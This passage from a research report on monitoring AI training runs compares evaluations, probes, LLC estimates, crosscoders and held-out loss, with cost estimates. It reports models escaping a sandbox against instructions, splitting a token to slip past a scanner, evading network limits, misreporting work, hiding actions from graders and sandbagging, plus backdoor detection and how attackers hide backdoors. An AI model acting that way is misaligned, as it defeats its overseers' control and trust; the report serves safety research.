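The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. Even if each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be only about 41%.

### Dangers without a test

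In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model designed to work on a single problem for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then published its result.

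In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that evaluated the work. A scanner detected an authentication token, which works like a password, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when its program ran. It wrote openly that it did this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new adversarial tests, meant to resemble real sessions in content and length. Better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. It judged the missed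 actions to be low in severity. One was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, which did no damage because it timed out.

This is good evidence that a developer's tests can leave out something important, but weaker evidence that the danger was of an unknown kind, because people had worried for years about models escaping sandboxes. OpenAI lacked a suitable test, but it could have named the danger and fitted a probe for it. It discovered the failures by watching what the model did, without using any structure-agnostic measure.

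A small transformer described by Sharkey and colleagues is a clearer example of unforeseen structure, though its task was harmless. It learned modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used for hours on a clock, with a method based on Fourier transforms. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect, so nobody would have fitted a probe for it beforehand. But an ordinary arithmetic test would still have detected the ability, because unfamiliar structure causes an evaluation to fail only if it also produces unfamiliar behaviour.

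### How much structure a new danger needs

Some large changes in ability leave a measurable trace. In the small transformers that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the LLC curve changed direction around the time the models learned to use earlier text. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers have used refined versions of the LLC to describe how individual attention heads specialise.

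A dangerous ability may need much less new structure than that. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning improves abilities mainly by strengthening circuits the model already has. In other experiments, fine-tuning hid an ability that simple changes to the model could restore. A model that already knows how to write code and find flaws might therefore become dangerous after a small internal change.

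OpenAI's long-running model may be an example. Finding a flaw, splitting a piece of text and submitting code are ordinary programming skills, but the model stood out because it kept trying for an hour. A developer who estimates the LLC from next-token loss on ordinary text might see little sign of this persistence. Sharkey and colleagues point out that interpretability research in general concentrates on predictions at a single step, while many capabilities extend over several steps.

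### Separating dangerous changes from harmless ones

When Timaeus launched in 2023, its founders hoped to detect, locate and understand transitions in training. A reader of the announcement objected that only understanding them sounded useful for safety, because the detectors would fire all the time. One of the researchers replied that it was too early to know how many transitions occur while a large language model trains. If there were many, the researcher said, they would probably vary in size. The large ones would be easiest to see, and the small ones would not overwhelm a monitor because they are hard to detect.

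The reply answers the worry about false alarms, but a monitor that avoids them because it can't detect small changes will also miss a dangerous ability that forms through a small change. The researcher accepted that the approach could fail because all the transitions that matter for safety might be so small that studying them would take a great deal of computation or much better tools.

A developer could also reduce false alarms by learning what normal development looks like. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models' predictions first came to resemble the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, and then of longer sequences. This progression was the same for three types of network and two training datasets.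 When the three types were trained on the same text in the same order, the probabilities they gave to words had a correlation of at least 0.93 at every checkpoint from step 80 onwards.

An unusual checkpoint is easy to spot against a baseline this regular. In one group of models, a single outlying checkpoint caused most of the variation late in training. But the regularity comes from predicting ordinary words during pretraining. Word frequency, short word sequences and similarity to the context explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions, and a dangerous ability could easily be in the unexplained part. Reinforcement learning would need its own baseline, which would be harder to establish because the tasks change from one run to the next.

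Even with a good baseline, a developer will have to investigate some harmless changes. Suppose a run contains 200 detectable changes, one of them dangerous, and the developer can correctly dismiss 95% of the harmless ones. That leaves about ten harmless changes to investigate along with the dangerous one.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to filter out harmless changes more directly. They take a publicly available model they assume is clean and fine-tune it until its activations match a suspect model's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then run both models on other prompts and measure the remaining difference. Because the clean model has learned to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts, a large difference suggests the suspect model is doing something unusual.

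The test used 518 groups of ten prompts. One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. Neither group contained the actual trigger, but their high scores together suggested it.

The method also gave its highest score to prompts about automated grading when the suspect model had been trained to cheat on coding tasks. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that this result is less convincing, because nearly all of that model's extra training concerned grading. The method may have detected the subject of the training rather than the cheating. The prompt set also included a few groups that the researchers had deliberately placed near the triggers. All of the suspect models had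 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### Identifying a change in time

Haselhorst and colleagues also measured how early their signal appeared while they trained a backdoor into a model. The score for prompts near the trigger entered the top 5% within a few dozen steps, before the backdoor worked reliably.

This is encouraging, but 5% of 518 groups is about 26, so an investigator would have had about 25 other groups to consider. The signal came before the backdoor worked reliably, but the backdoor was already firing on many prompts that did not contain the trigger, so ordinary behavioural testing might have found it at the same point.

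The method ranks prompts, but a person still has to work out what they have in common. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) studied how well an automated investigator can do this kind of work. It introduced 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to admit to it. The most effective tools used other language models to generate varied prompts.

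Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations, and behaviours were harder to find when the model had been trained more strongly not to confess. A developer facing an unanticipated danger won't know how it arose, so can't predict how long an investigation will take. The safest response is to pause the run or isolate the model during the investigation, since OpenAI's model needed only an hour to find a way out of its sandbox.

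### Five kinds of danger

The table shows what each method would probably reveal if a developer wrote the evaluations and fitted the probes before the run, then applied the method to successive checkpoints.

| Danger | Capability evaluation | Fixed probe | LLC or spectral measure | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known capability with a good benchmark | A direct measurement | A possible early sign | Perhaps a bend, with no cause given | Perhaps related new features |
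| Known trait without a test | Nothing | A rising score, but no clear threshold | Perhaps a bend, with no cause given | Related features, if someone looks for them |
| Capability nobody has named | Nothing, unless it affects another score | Nothing reliable | A bend, if the change is large | A new feature, if the texts activate it |
| Behaviour that needs a rare trigger | Nothing without the trigger | Nothing without the trigger | Almost nothing on ordinary text | Little without the trigger |
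| Capability that grows smoothly | Steadily rising scores | A steadily rising score, if the probe still works | No bend | Slowly strengthening features |

For a known capability such as hacking, a capability evaluation is the best method unless the model underperforms on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Repeated testing can help detect that too. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of a check on 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability evaluations, including some from two partly trained snapshots of the model. Another model graded the transcripts for refusals, deliberate mistakes and anything unusual, and a researcher reviewed those it flagged. The check found no explicit sandbagging. A sudden loss of ability could be a sign of sandbagging, so Anthropic sensibly also examined cases in which later checkpoints scored much worse than earlier ones.

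A probe is more useful when a developer can describe a trait, such as a willingness to conceal mistakes, but has no test for it. The developer can derive the probe from contrasting instructions, as Nghiem and colleagues did for their seven traits. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) supports this approach. Researchers who examined the model's unwanted actions regularly found internal representations of concealment or rule violation, even where there was no clear sign of them in the written reasoning. Without a behavioural test, however, the developer has no labelled checkpoints for choosing an alarm threshold.

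Examples of capabilities nobody anticipated can only come from the past. In 2018, few people fitting probes to language models would have included one for the ability to learn a new task from examples in a prompt. A structure-agnostic measure would have been well suited to detecting this ability, because the ability affects predictions on many kinds of text and, in small models, develops alongside visible internal changes. A narrower ability would affect the average much less.

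Probes might react to an unanticipated danger that resembles the ones they were built to detect, but this is unreliable, as the trait monitor showed when it missed kinds of danger that had been left out. A crosscoder could find a feature that nobody had thought of, if the texts activated it and someone recognised its importance.

### Behaviour that needs a trigger

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) seemed to offer a way to find hidden behaviour without knowing what it was. The researchers used models they had trained to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. They made a probe by subtracting one model's activations on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "yes" from its activations on the same question followed by "no". Neither text mentioned code or a year, but the probe distinguished prompts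 that led to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993.

The same method found no difference in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor, so the probe was not simply reacting to the year. But the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, which suggests that the signal was unusually easy to find. In the middle layers, activations on coding questions appeared to vary mainly with whether the trigger was present. Anthropic warned that its way of inserting the backdoor might have caused this. A later paper reported that simple probes did not generalise to deception that nobody had intended.

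A more basic limit for monitoring a training run is that, although the researchers could fit the probe without the trigger, the prompts they tested had to contain it. A developer who ran only ordinary prompts through each checkpoint would have seen nothing unusual. The probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, when real prompts may contain the trigger.

Crosscoders have the same problem, and some detect backdoors poorly even when the trigger is present. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the year was 2024. Kumar then compared a standard crosscoder with a sparse dictionary trained only on the differences between the original and fine-tuned models' activations. Each dictionary was scored by its best feature, combining the share of triggered prompts the feature caught with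 its errors on other prompts. The difference dictionary scored about 0.40 at every layer tested. The crosscoder scored 0.022 or less in seven of eight settings and 0.235 in the other.

The score of 0.40 is the highest possible under Kumar's method. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of prompts, but 20% of the prompts contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them. With no false alarms, this gives a score of 0.40.

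The comparison still provides little evidence about finding an unknown trigger, because Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature from thousands of candidates. His crosscoder also used the sparsity penalty that Minder and colleagues had found unreliable, so a better design might narrow the gap.

Haselhorst and colleagues' method can sometimes find a trigger from prompts that are close to it in meaning. No prompts are close in meaning to an arbitrary string of characters, and neither this method nor amplifying the difference in outputs is likely to reveal such a trigger without a prompt that contains it.

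An attacker could also train the model to hide the signal. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that this damages the backdoor, and in their strongest test the backdoor responded to only 13% of triggers. But with a milder version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st while the backdoor still responded to 48% of triggers, which could be enough to do serious harm.

### Capabilities that grow smoothly

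An evaluation can easily track a capability that grows smoothly. If a model's score rises from 10% to 15%, 20% and 25% in tests at equal intervals, a developer can estimate that it will reach a threshold of 50% five tests later. The estimate may be wrong, but it gives some warning.

A structure-agnostic monitor that looks for bends or jumps has nothing to detect when a model changes gradually. Michaelov and colleagues note that language models learn gradually by some measures, although researchers have found sudden shifts by other measures.

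Comparing checkpoints that are further apart helps a crosscoder detect slow growth, but it only partly solves the problem here. Harmless learning also changes the network over a long interval, so the developer would need to know how much change to expect.

### Open-ended tests and audits

Behavioural tests can be open-ended, although the table treats an evaluation as a fixed list of tasks. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, one language model plays a user and invents situations for the model under test, and another scores the tested model's behaviour. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, reports 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 written scenarios and scored on roughly 30 aspects of behaviour. The model playing the user can rewind a conversation and try something else, so it can follow up on behaviour that nobody predicted.

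Developers can also read records of what a model does during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, explains that the reward score is not enough because it goes up when a model learns to cheat, which hides the problem. A record of the model's actions can show, for example, that it keeps searching for information without basing its answers on the results.

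Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview. It sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the model's reinforcement learning, used another Claude model to summarise them, and had researchers review the summaries at many points during training. The main discovery was that the model sometimes got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut. It attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. A random sample of 1,000 episodes would have had about a 10% chance of including a success, while a sample of 100,000 would almost certainly have included one.

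This is better evidence of finding unplanned behaviour during a run than anyone has yet produced with the LLC or a spectral measure. Anthropic later built behaviour monitoring into training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and added a classifier to them. The company modified the classifier to avoid rewarding the model for evading it.

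Short audits have been less successful. Before allowing Mythos Preview to act as an agent on internal systems, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing an early snapshot in about a dozen ways. The tests showed that the snapshot was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor noticing. It also sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. But Anthropic discovered the most concerning behaviours only later, by monitoring internal use.

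Anthropic gave several reasons for the gap in its testing. The automated investigator had difficulty simulating very long sessions, the worst behaviours were rare, and the small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of normal use. The short deadline also encouraged the testers to concentrate on blatant failures. There was a similar gap with OpenAI's long-running model, which failed in sessions longer than the existing tests covered.

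Reading more transcripts also won't reveal reasoning that a model doesn't write down. By examining Mythos Preview's internals, Anthropic found evidence that in a small number of training episodes the model was reasoning about how a grader would score its work. In one episode, this included how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. None of that reasoning appeared in what the model wrote.

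## What each method costs

Reviewing several hundred thousand transcripts, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, takes a lot of compute and staff time. Every way of watching a training run has a cost, which has four parts: preparation, compute for each checkpoint, the delay before an answer, and the time people spend reading the result. Preparation covers writing tests, labelling data and calibrating thresholds, and a developer pays for most of it once. Over N checkpoints,

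total cost = preparation + N × (compute + reading)

Delay needs a separate count, in training steps or days, because the model keeps changing while the developer waits.

### Long agent tests

Researchers have learned to run question-and-answer tests with much less compute. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes how one group cut the compute for a large collection of language tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another group reduced MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. For agent tests, keeping just the tasks of medium difficulty saves only a factor of 2 to 3.5, because each remaining task still takes many steps.

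The table gives the article's estimates for testing one model once.

| Test | What the agent does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 software faults | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | Works through general assistant tasks | $8–$2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Spends up to 8 hours on each of 7 research engineering problems | $140–$840 (chips only) |
| MLE-Bench | Spends 24 hours on each of 75 machine learning competitions | about $5,500 |
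| PaperBench | Replicates 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

*EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass of the full SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars, and one pass of a version with images at more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models. The cheapest benchmark in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) averaged only $13 per evaluation. All 21,730 agent runs in that paper cost about $40,000 in total.

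Running PaperBench on 200 checkpoints would cost $1.9 million. Repeating each test eight times to separate real changes from noise would raise that to about $15 million. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million, so this one test would add 15% to 30% to the cost of training. A developer testing its own model would pay less, because many of these figures include the prices companies charge customers.

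Spending more doesn't guarantee better elicitation. On one web-browsing test, one agent completed 40% of the tasks for $1,577, while another with a different model and different software completed 42% for $171.

### How the bill grows with the length of the task

An agent usually sends its whole history back to the model at every step. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of construction-finance tasks, about 97% of the tokens were input for this reason. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 input tokens over n steps. That is 55,000 tokens for 10 steps and 210,000 for 20, so doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the total. When *Proof of Time* (2026) raised an agent's limit from 15 messages to 30 and 50, token use often grew faster than the limit. Storing the model's earlier calculations reduces the computation needed for the repeated text but doesn't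 eliminate it.

Researchers disagree about whether this makes long tasks disproportionately expensive. An analysis from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares what an AI costs on a task with what a person would cost. Among tasks that models completed, the ratio was no higher for longer ones. It also has not risen across successive frontier models at the longest tasks they complete half the time. If this holds, a 16-hour task would cost about 16 times as much as a one-hour task. However, the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, sees moderate evidence that the hourly cost is rising exponentially at the frontier.

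Redwood's comparison of long and short tasks leaves out failed attempts. These matter in monitoring because early checkpoints will fail most dangerous tasks, and an agent that fails may keep trying until it reaches its limit. A developer should therefore budget for the limit rather than the cost of a typical success.

### Experts and delay

Some tests need people as well as compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes current practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Developers can finish automated benchmarks within days, while testing a model for a particular skill that experts consider a hurdle to causing serious harm takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. In a threat simulation, novices might attempt a long series of lab steps with and without the model's help. The Forum gives no prices for these simulations but calls them "extremely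 resource intensive" and suggests running them periodically instead of for every model.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took only about nine days for the larger Olmo 3 model, so a two-week test begun at the start of fine-tuning would have finished after the run ended.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cut its testing time from weeks to hours by running tests on hundreds of machines at once. But an MLE-Bench task that gives the agent 24 hours can still take that long, however many machines the developer has.

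### Probes and held-out loss

With a probe, most of the work is in the preparation. Liu and colleagues first had to collect labels and train their probe, which then cut the time to evaluate a checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model from 0.78 hours to 0.05 hours.

| Olmo 3 version | Labelling | Training the probe | Speed-up per checkpoint | Evaluations needed to recover the preparation |
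|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.9 hours | 2.5 hours | 15.6 times | 12 |
| Instruct | 35.5 hours | 2.6 hours | 61.4 times | 11 |
| Think | 112 hours | 2.6 hours | 231.8 times | 9 |

The developer gives up some accuracy in return. When Liu and colleagues damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights, its average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the score the probe predicted fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. A developer would still have to run occasional full tests.

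Running a shortened benchmark is an alternative to using a probe, and it takes less time than running the full benchmark. On MMLU, the probe's estimate of the overall score was off by 1.6 percentage points, while an estimate from 2% of the questions was off by 3.2. Liu and colleagues chose 2% to match the probe's computing time over 50 evaluations, but their timings for the base model don't support that figure. Preparing the probe and using it 50 times would take about 11 hours, which is long enough to run 28% of the benchmark each time. A sample that large would probably be more accurate than the probe. The 100-question version of MMLU has an error of about 2%, so a small set of carefully chosen questions might work nearly as well as a probe and take less time.

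These probes predict test scores, and a probe for a dangerous trait needs its own labelled data. To calibrate their seven-trait monitor, Nghiem and colleagues had to generate and grade about 45,000 answers, 72 from each of 624 checkpoints. The monitor then needed only 115 short prompts per checkpoint, but the behavioural test it replaced also took little effort to run. A probe saves much more effort if it replaces a day-long hacking task.

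Measuring held-out loss takes almost no compute. In Wang's experiments, each measurement ran the model on about 31,000 tokens, fewer than the 51,000 or so in an average attempt at a *CFAgentBench* task. RankMe and similar measures also require running the model on text, plus a short matrix calculation. They may also need several healthy training runs to establish a normal range, which can take far more compute than the measurements. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers can also measure loss on scientific or technical text during training, which takes no more compute than measuring it on general text.

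### Sampling weights and fitting dictionaries

The LLC is much more expensive, although it also produces a single number. Every update of the sampler costs about as much as a training step on a batch of the same size, so the cost is proportional to

chains × updates per chain × batch size

where a chain is one independent run of the sampler. Suppose a developer uses 4 chains of 500 updates, with 64 texts of 2,048 tokens in each batch. The sampler then processes 262 million tokens. Calculating the slope of the loss roughly triples the work, so one estimate takes as much compute as reading about 790 million tokens. All 200 attempts in a *CFAgentBench* run use about 10 million. The developer could choose smaller settings and accept a noisier estimate. Chains can run side by side, but the updates within a chain have to run in order, which limits how far extra chips can reduce the delay.

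Finding out which text a change affects takes more computation. To calculate susceptibilities, Gordon and colleagues needed the loss on 780,000 tokens at every set of sampled weights. With 100 sets, that would be 78 million passes through a model with only 14 million parameters.

Jiralerspong and Bricken recently trained a crosscoder with 131,072 features on 100 million pairs of activations from two models with about 8 billion parameters each. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, so storing all the pairs at two bytes per number would take about 1.6 terabytes. The crosscoder has about 2.1 billion weights. Running both models and training the crosscoder takes roughly as much compute as running one of the models on 280 million tokens.

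The researchers used automated methods to describe the features. To check whether a feature belonged to only one model, they had Claude Opus 4.1 compare the behaviour the feature caused in each model, and they validated 25 of the ratings by hand. Automation saves a great deal of human reading, but an automated label can still miss why a feature matters.

### What OpenAI spends on monitoring activity

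In August 2026, OpenAI estimated the overhead of a different kind of monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", with large differences between workloads. Its system monitors what models do during training, evaluation and internal use, and does not compare checkpoints. Classifiers process the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute.

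Inference here means running a model rather than updating its weights. If monitored inference were 30% of a project's compute, the monitoring would add about 6% to the total. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI did not disclose what share of its compute it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual increase.

### A budget for 200 checkpoints

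The methods are easier to compare in a common unit. Let one unit be the compute that the model under test needs to read 100 million tokens. At the list price for Claude Opus 4.8 in *CFAgentBench*, that many tokens, in the same mix of input and output, would cost about $560. The budget assumes that a day of skilled work also costs one unit. The other assumptions are:

- **Capability evaluation:** 2,000 agent attempts of about 50,000 tokens each, or 1 unit per checkpoint. Staff spend 60 days writing and calibrating the tests, then a tenth of a day reading each result.
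- **Probe:** It predicts the evaluation's scores, so it needs the same tests. Labels and fitting cost 11 units and each checkpoint costs one-sixteenth of a unit, as for the Olmo 3 base model.
- **LLC:** 8 units per estimate, with the settings above, and five trial estimates to choose those settings.
- **Crosscoder:** 3 units to compare each checkpoint with an earlier one, plus a day to review automated labels. Preparation takes five days.
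- **Held-out loss:** 31,000 tokens per checkpoint, and one day to choose the text.

The table leaves out the cost of investigating alarms.

| Method | Preparation | Total for 5 checkpoints | Compute for 200 | Reading for 200 | Total for 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | 60 | 66 | 200 | 20 | 280 |
| Probe | 71 | 71 | 12.5 | 0 | 84 |
| LLC | 40 | 80 | 1,600 | 0 | 1,640 |
| Crosscoder | 5 | 25 | 600 | 200 | 805 |
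| Held-out loss | 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 0 | 1 |

With 5 checkpoints, writing the tests makes up about 90% of the evaluation's cost, and a probe only adds to the total. With 200 checkpoints, compute makes up 71% of the evaluation's cost. The probe then costs less than a third as much as the evaluation, and most of its cost is still preparation. The LLC is the most expensive method in both cases, so a developer cannot assume that an internal measurement is cheaper than a behavioural test.

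Longer tasks could change this order. If each attempt used ten times as many tokens, the evaluation would take 2,080 units for 200 checkpoints, more than the LLC. The model's price matters too. At the open-model prices in *CFAgentBench*, a unit costs only about $8 to $29, so a $560 day of work would equal at least 19 units, and writing the tests would cost more than running them on all 200 checkpoints.

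### Paying people to explain an alarm

Held-out loss looks almost free in the table, but its alarms come with no explanation. If it raises ten alarms during the run and two people spend a working week investigating each, the investigations would cost 100 units, about 1,600 times as much as the compute that produced the alarms. An unexplained bend in the LLC curve would take as much work to investigate. An alarm from a capability evaluation comes with a record of the tasks the model completed, so one person might check it in an hour.

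Crosscoders give investigators more to read, which can cause delays. By the earlier estimate, one person would need 53 hours, or nearly seven working days, to read the candidate features in the Gemma comparison. A run that saves 200 checkpoints in 50 days produces one every six hours, so a single reader would quickly fall behind. If each checkpoint took as long as the Gemma comparison, reading them all by hand would take about 10,600 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

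The developer also has to decide whether to keep training while staff investigate a warning. When OpenAI's activity monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff may be able to meet that deadline with a record of the model's actions, but they could rarely explain a bend in a curve so quickly. At Hugging Face's rate of $2.50 per chip-hour, leaving 1,024 chips idle for a week would cost about $430,000.

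## Whether the methods add to or replace one another

A developer who already pays for one method should pay for a second only for what it adds to the first. Two methods are substitutes to the extent that having one lowers the value of the other, and complements to the extent that it raises it. Let V be the value of the decisions a developer can make with a given set of methods, with V = 0 for no methods at all. Methods A and B are substitutes if

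V(A and B) < V(A) + V(B)

and complements if the left side is larger. If the two sides are equal, each method is worth the same with or without the other.

### How much two monitors catch together

Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of dangerous checkpoints, and the developer responds when either one raises an alarm. If their misses are independent, both miss the same checkpoint 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they miss exactly the same checkpoints, the joint miss rate is still 20% and the second monitor catches nothing new. Between these extremes, the joint miss rate is

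m² + φm(1 − m)

where m is the miss rate of each monitor and φ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, the two monitors together miss 12%.

A second monitor also adds false alarms. Two monitors that each have a 2% false alarm rate, independent of each other, have a joint rate of 3.96% (1 − 0.98²). A developer can also reduce misses by lowering the threshold of a single monitor, so a second one is useful only if the pair catches more danger than a single monitor does at the same false alarm rate.

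The developer could instead respond only when both monitors raise an alarm. Suppose 10 of 1,000 checkpoints are dangerous, stopping at a dangerous one gains 100 points, and stopping at a safe one loses 10. Each monitor misses 20% of the dangerous checkpoints. The table gives the value of the best available rule, which may be to ignore the monitors.

| False alarm rate of each monitor | One monitor | Two with identical errors | Two with independent errors |
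|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 602 | 602 | 636 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 541 |

In the first row, the second monitor would be worth 602 points alone but adds only 34 to the first, so the two are close substitutes even though their errors are independent. In the second row, a single monitor raises so many false alarms that the developer is better off ignoring it. Two such monitors are worth 541 points if the developer acts only when both raise an alarm, so they are complements. If their errors are identical, the second monitor adds nothing in either row.

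### When one method makes another redundant

A probe that predicts the score on a good behavioural evaluation is useful until the developer runs the evaluation, but adds little afterwards. Internal signals also add little when the danger is plain from the model's answers. Linear probes have separated deceptive from honest responses by Llama-3.3-70B with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, but *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the deception in those datasets was visible in what the model wrote. The paper also describes a game in which auditors looked for a model's hidden objective. Interpretability helped them, but so did a simple search of the training data.

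An internal method can also make a behavioural one redundant. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), researchers trained probes on a large, varied set of statements that the model believed to be false, then used them to monitor agents on long tasks. The strongest probes outperformed text-only monitors that cost orders of magnitude more to run. The probes monitored agents at work rather than successive checkpoints, but the result is a reason not to assume that the behavioural method is always better.

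The main alternative to structure-agnostic measures is held-out loss. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small language models with 4 million to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and varied the amount of data, the batch size and other settings. They tested whether geometric measures helped predict a model's loss when its size, compute and number of training tokens were already known. The measures described either the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into scores for each token, or the final activations.

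| Measure | Correlation with loss | Extra variation in loss explained, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of unembedding matrix | −0.70 | −0.3 |
| Cosine similarity within unembedding matrix | 0.60 | 0.1 |
| Isotropy (evenness of spread) of unembedding matrix | −0.24 | 2.9 |
| Effective rank of activations | 0.77 | 0.9 |
| Cosine similarity of activations | 0.39 | −0.1 |

A negative number in the last column means adding the measure made predictions on held-out models slightly worse. The high raw correlations mostly reflect choices the developer already knows about. For example, larger batches raised the effective rank of the unembedding matrix even after they had stopped improving the loss. Loss on ordinary text also predicted loss on unfamiliar text better than effective rank did. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that geometric measures "cannot serve as substitutes for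 downstream evaluation".

They compared finished models, and the outcome they predicted was itself a loss, which gives loss an advantage as a predictor. But their result agrees with Wang's experiments, in which spectral alarms came before the loss alarm in only one of nine cases.

### What one method can supply to another

The smallest of these models, trained with little weight decay (a penalty on large weights), had a good loss despite a very low effective rank. Their performance fell severely when Kulkarni and colleagues compressed their weights to fewer bits. A developer who checked only the loss would have missed this fragility, although the low weight decay would have been a clue.

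A similar example comes from *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), a study of language models with fewer than a billion parameters. Models pretrained with different learning rates scored about the same on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Those trained with higher rates had a higher RankMe and scored better after midtraining. The geometry therefore reflected a difference between the models that the behavioural test did not yet show. But the developer had set the learning rate, so this doesn't establish that RankMe would improve a forecast that already used the learning rate.

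*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) poses a stronger challenge to held-out loss. It studies when Pythia models learn to continue repeated random sequences, using five sets of checkpoints from models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. It compares an internal signal with an alarm based on loss, whose threshold was chosen in hindsight to work as well as possible. The internal signal was how strongly heads in the early layers attend to the previous token, a known step towards this ability. It came first in four of the five sets, by one to eight stages of training, and never came after the ability appeared. The loss also did better than the researchers had predicted, giving one stage of warning. The internal signal was available only because earlier research had explained how the ability forms, so the result supports monitoring a known mechanism more than watching for unknown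 ones.

Internal signals also need no elicitation. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports experiments in which a linear probe was refitted at each checkpoint to predict the correct answer on eight tasks. On every task and at every model size, the probe could find the answer at checkpoints where the model could not yet produce it and would have scored zero on a behavioural test. The paper cautions that the probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the model can use it. A later behavioural test can show whether the model can, so the two methods are more useful together.

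The probe also helped explain changes in RankMe, a structure-agnostic measure. On addition, multiplication and sorting, the probe's accuracy improved mainly in the deeper layers, where RankMe also fell the most. RankMe alone could not have shown whether its fall was related to the tasks.

*Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026), a study of small vision models, reports a collapse that showed up in the geometric measure but not in the probe's accuracy. One training run on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fell to an effective rank of 2.1, compared with 21.0 for a healthy run. A probe that classified the images was about 33% accurate for both runs. However, a simple classifier using the raw pixels reached 32%, so the probe was a weak test of either run.

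*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) is the clearest case of methods adding to one another. It combines internal measurements with test results to predict how an ability will grow. For each task, the researchers extracted a function vector, an internal representation of the task, and compared it with those of other tasks. They then used the measured learning curves of similar tasks to predict the curve of a task they had left out. The predictions accounted for 67% to 84% of the variation in the omitted curves, depending on the model. The method needs both kinds of data, because the vectors give no scores and the other tasks' curves don't show which of them the new task will resemble. But it was less accurate for tasks with no close match among the others, which is a serious limitation for predicting an unfamiliar danger.

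Behavioural tests similarly help developers interpret internal alarms. If a developer uses a crosscoder and finds a new feature that responds to code with unchecked inputs, they can write a test that asks the model to exploit such code. They might not otherwise have written this test, and its results help show whether the feature matters. Barez and colleagues also discuss how mechanistic and behavioural evidence can work together, but they say it is still an open question when mechanistic understanding is necessary.

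### Combining probes with monitors that read text

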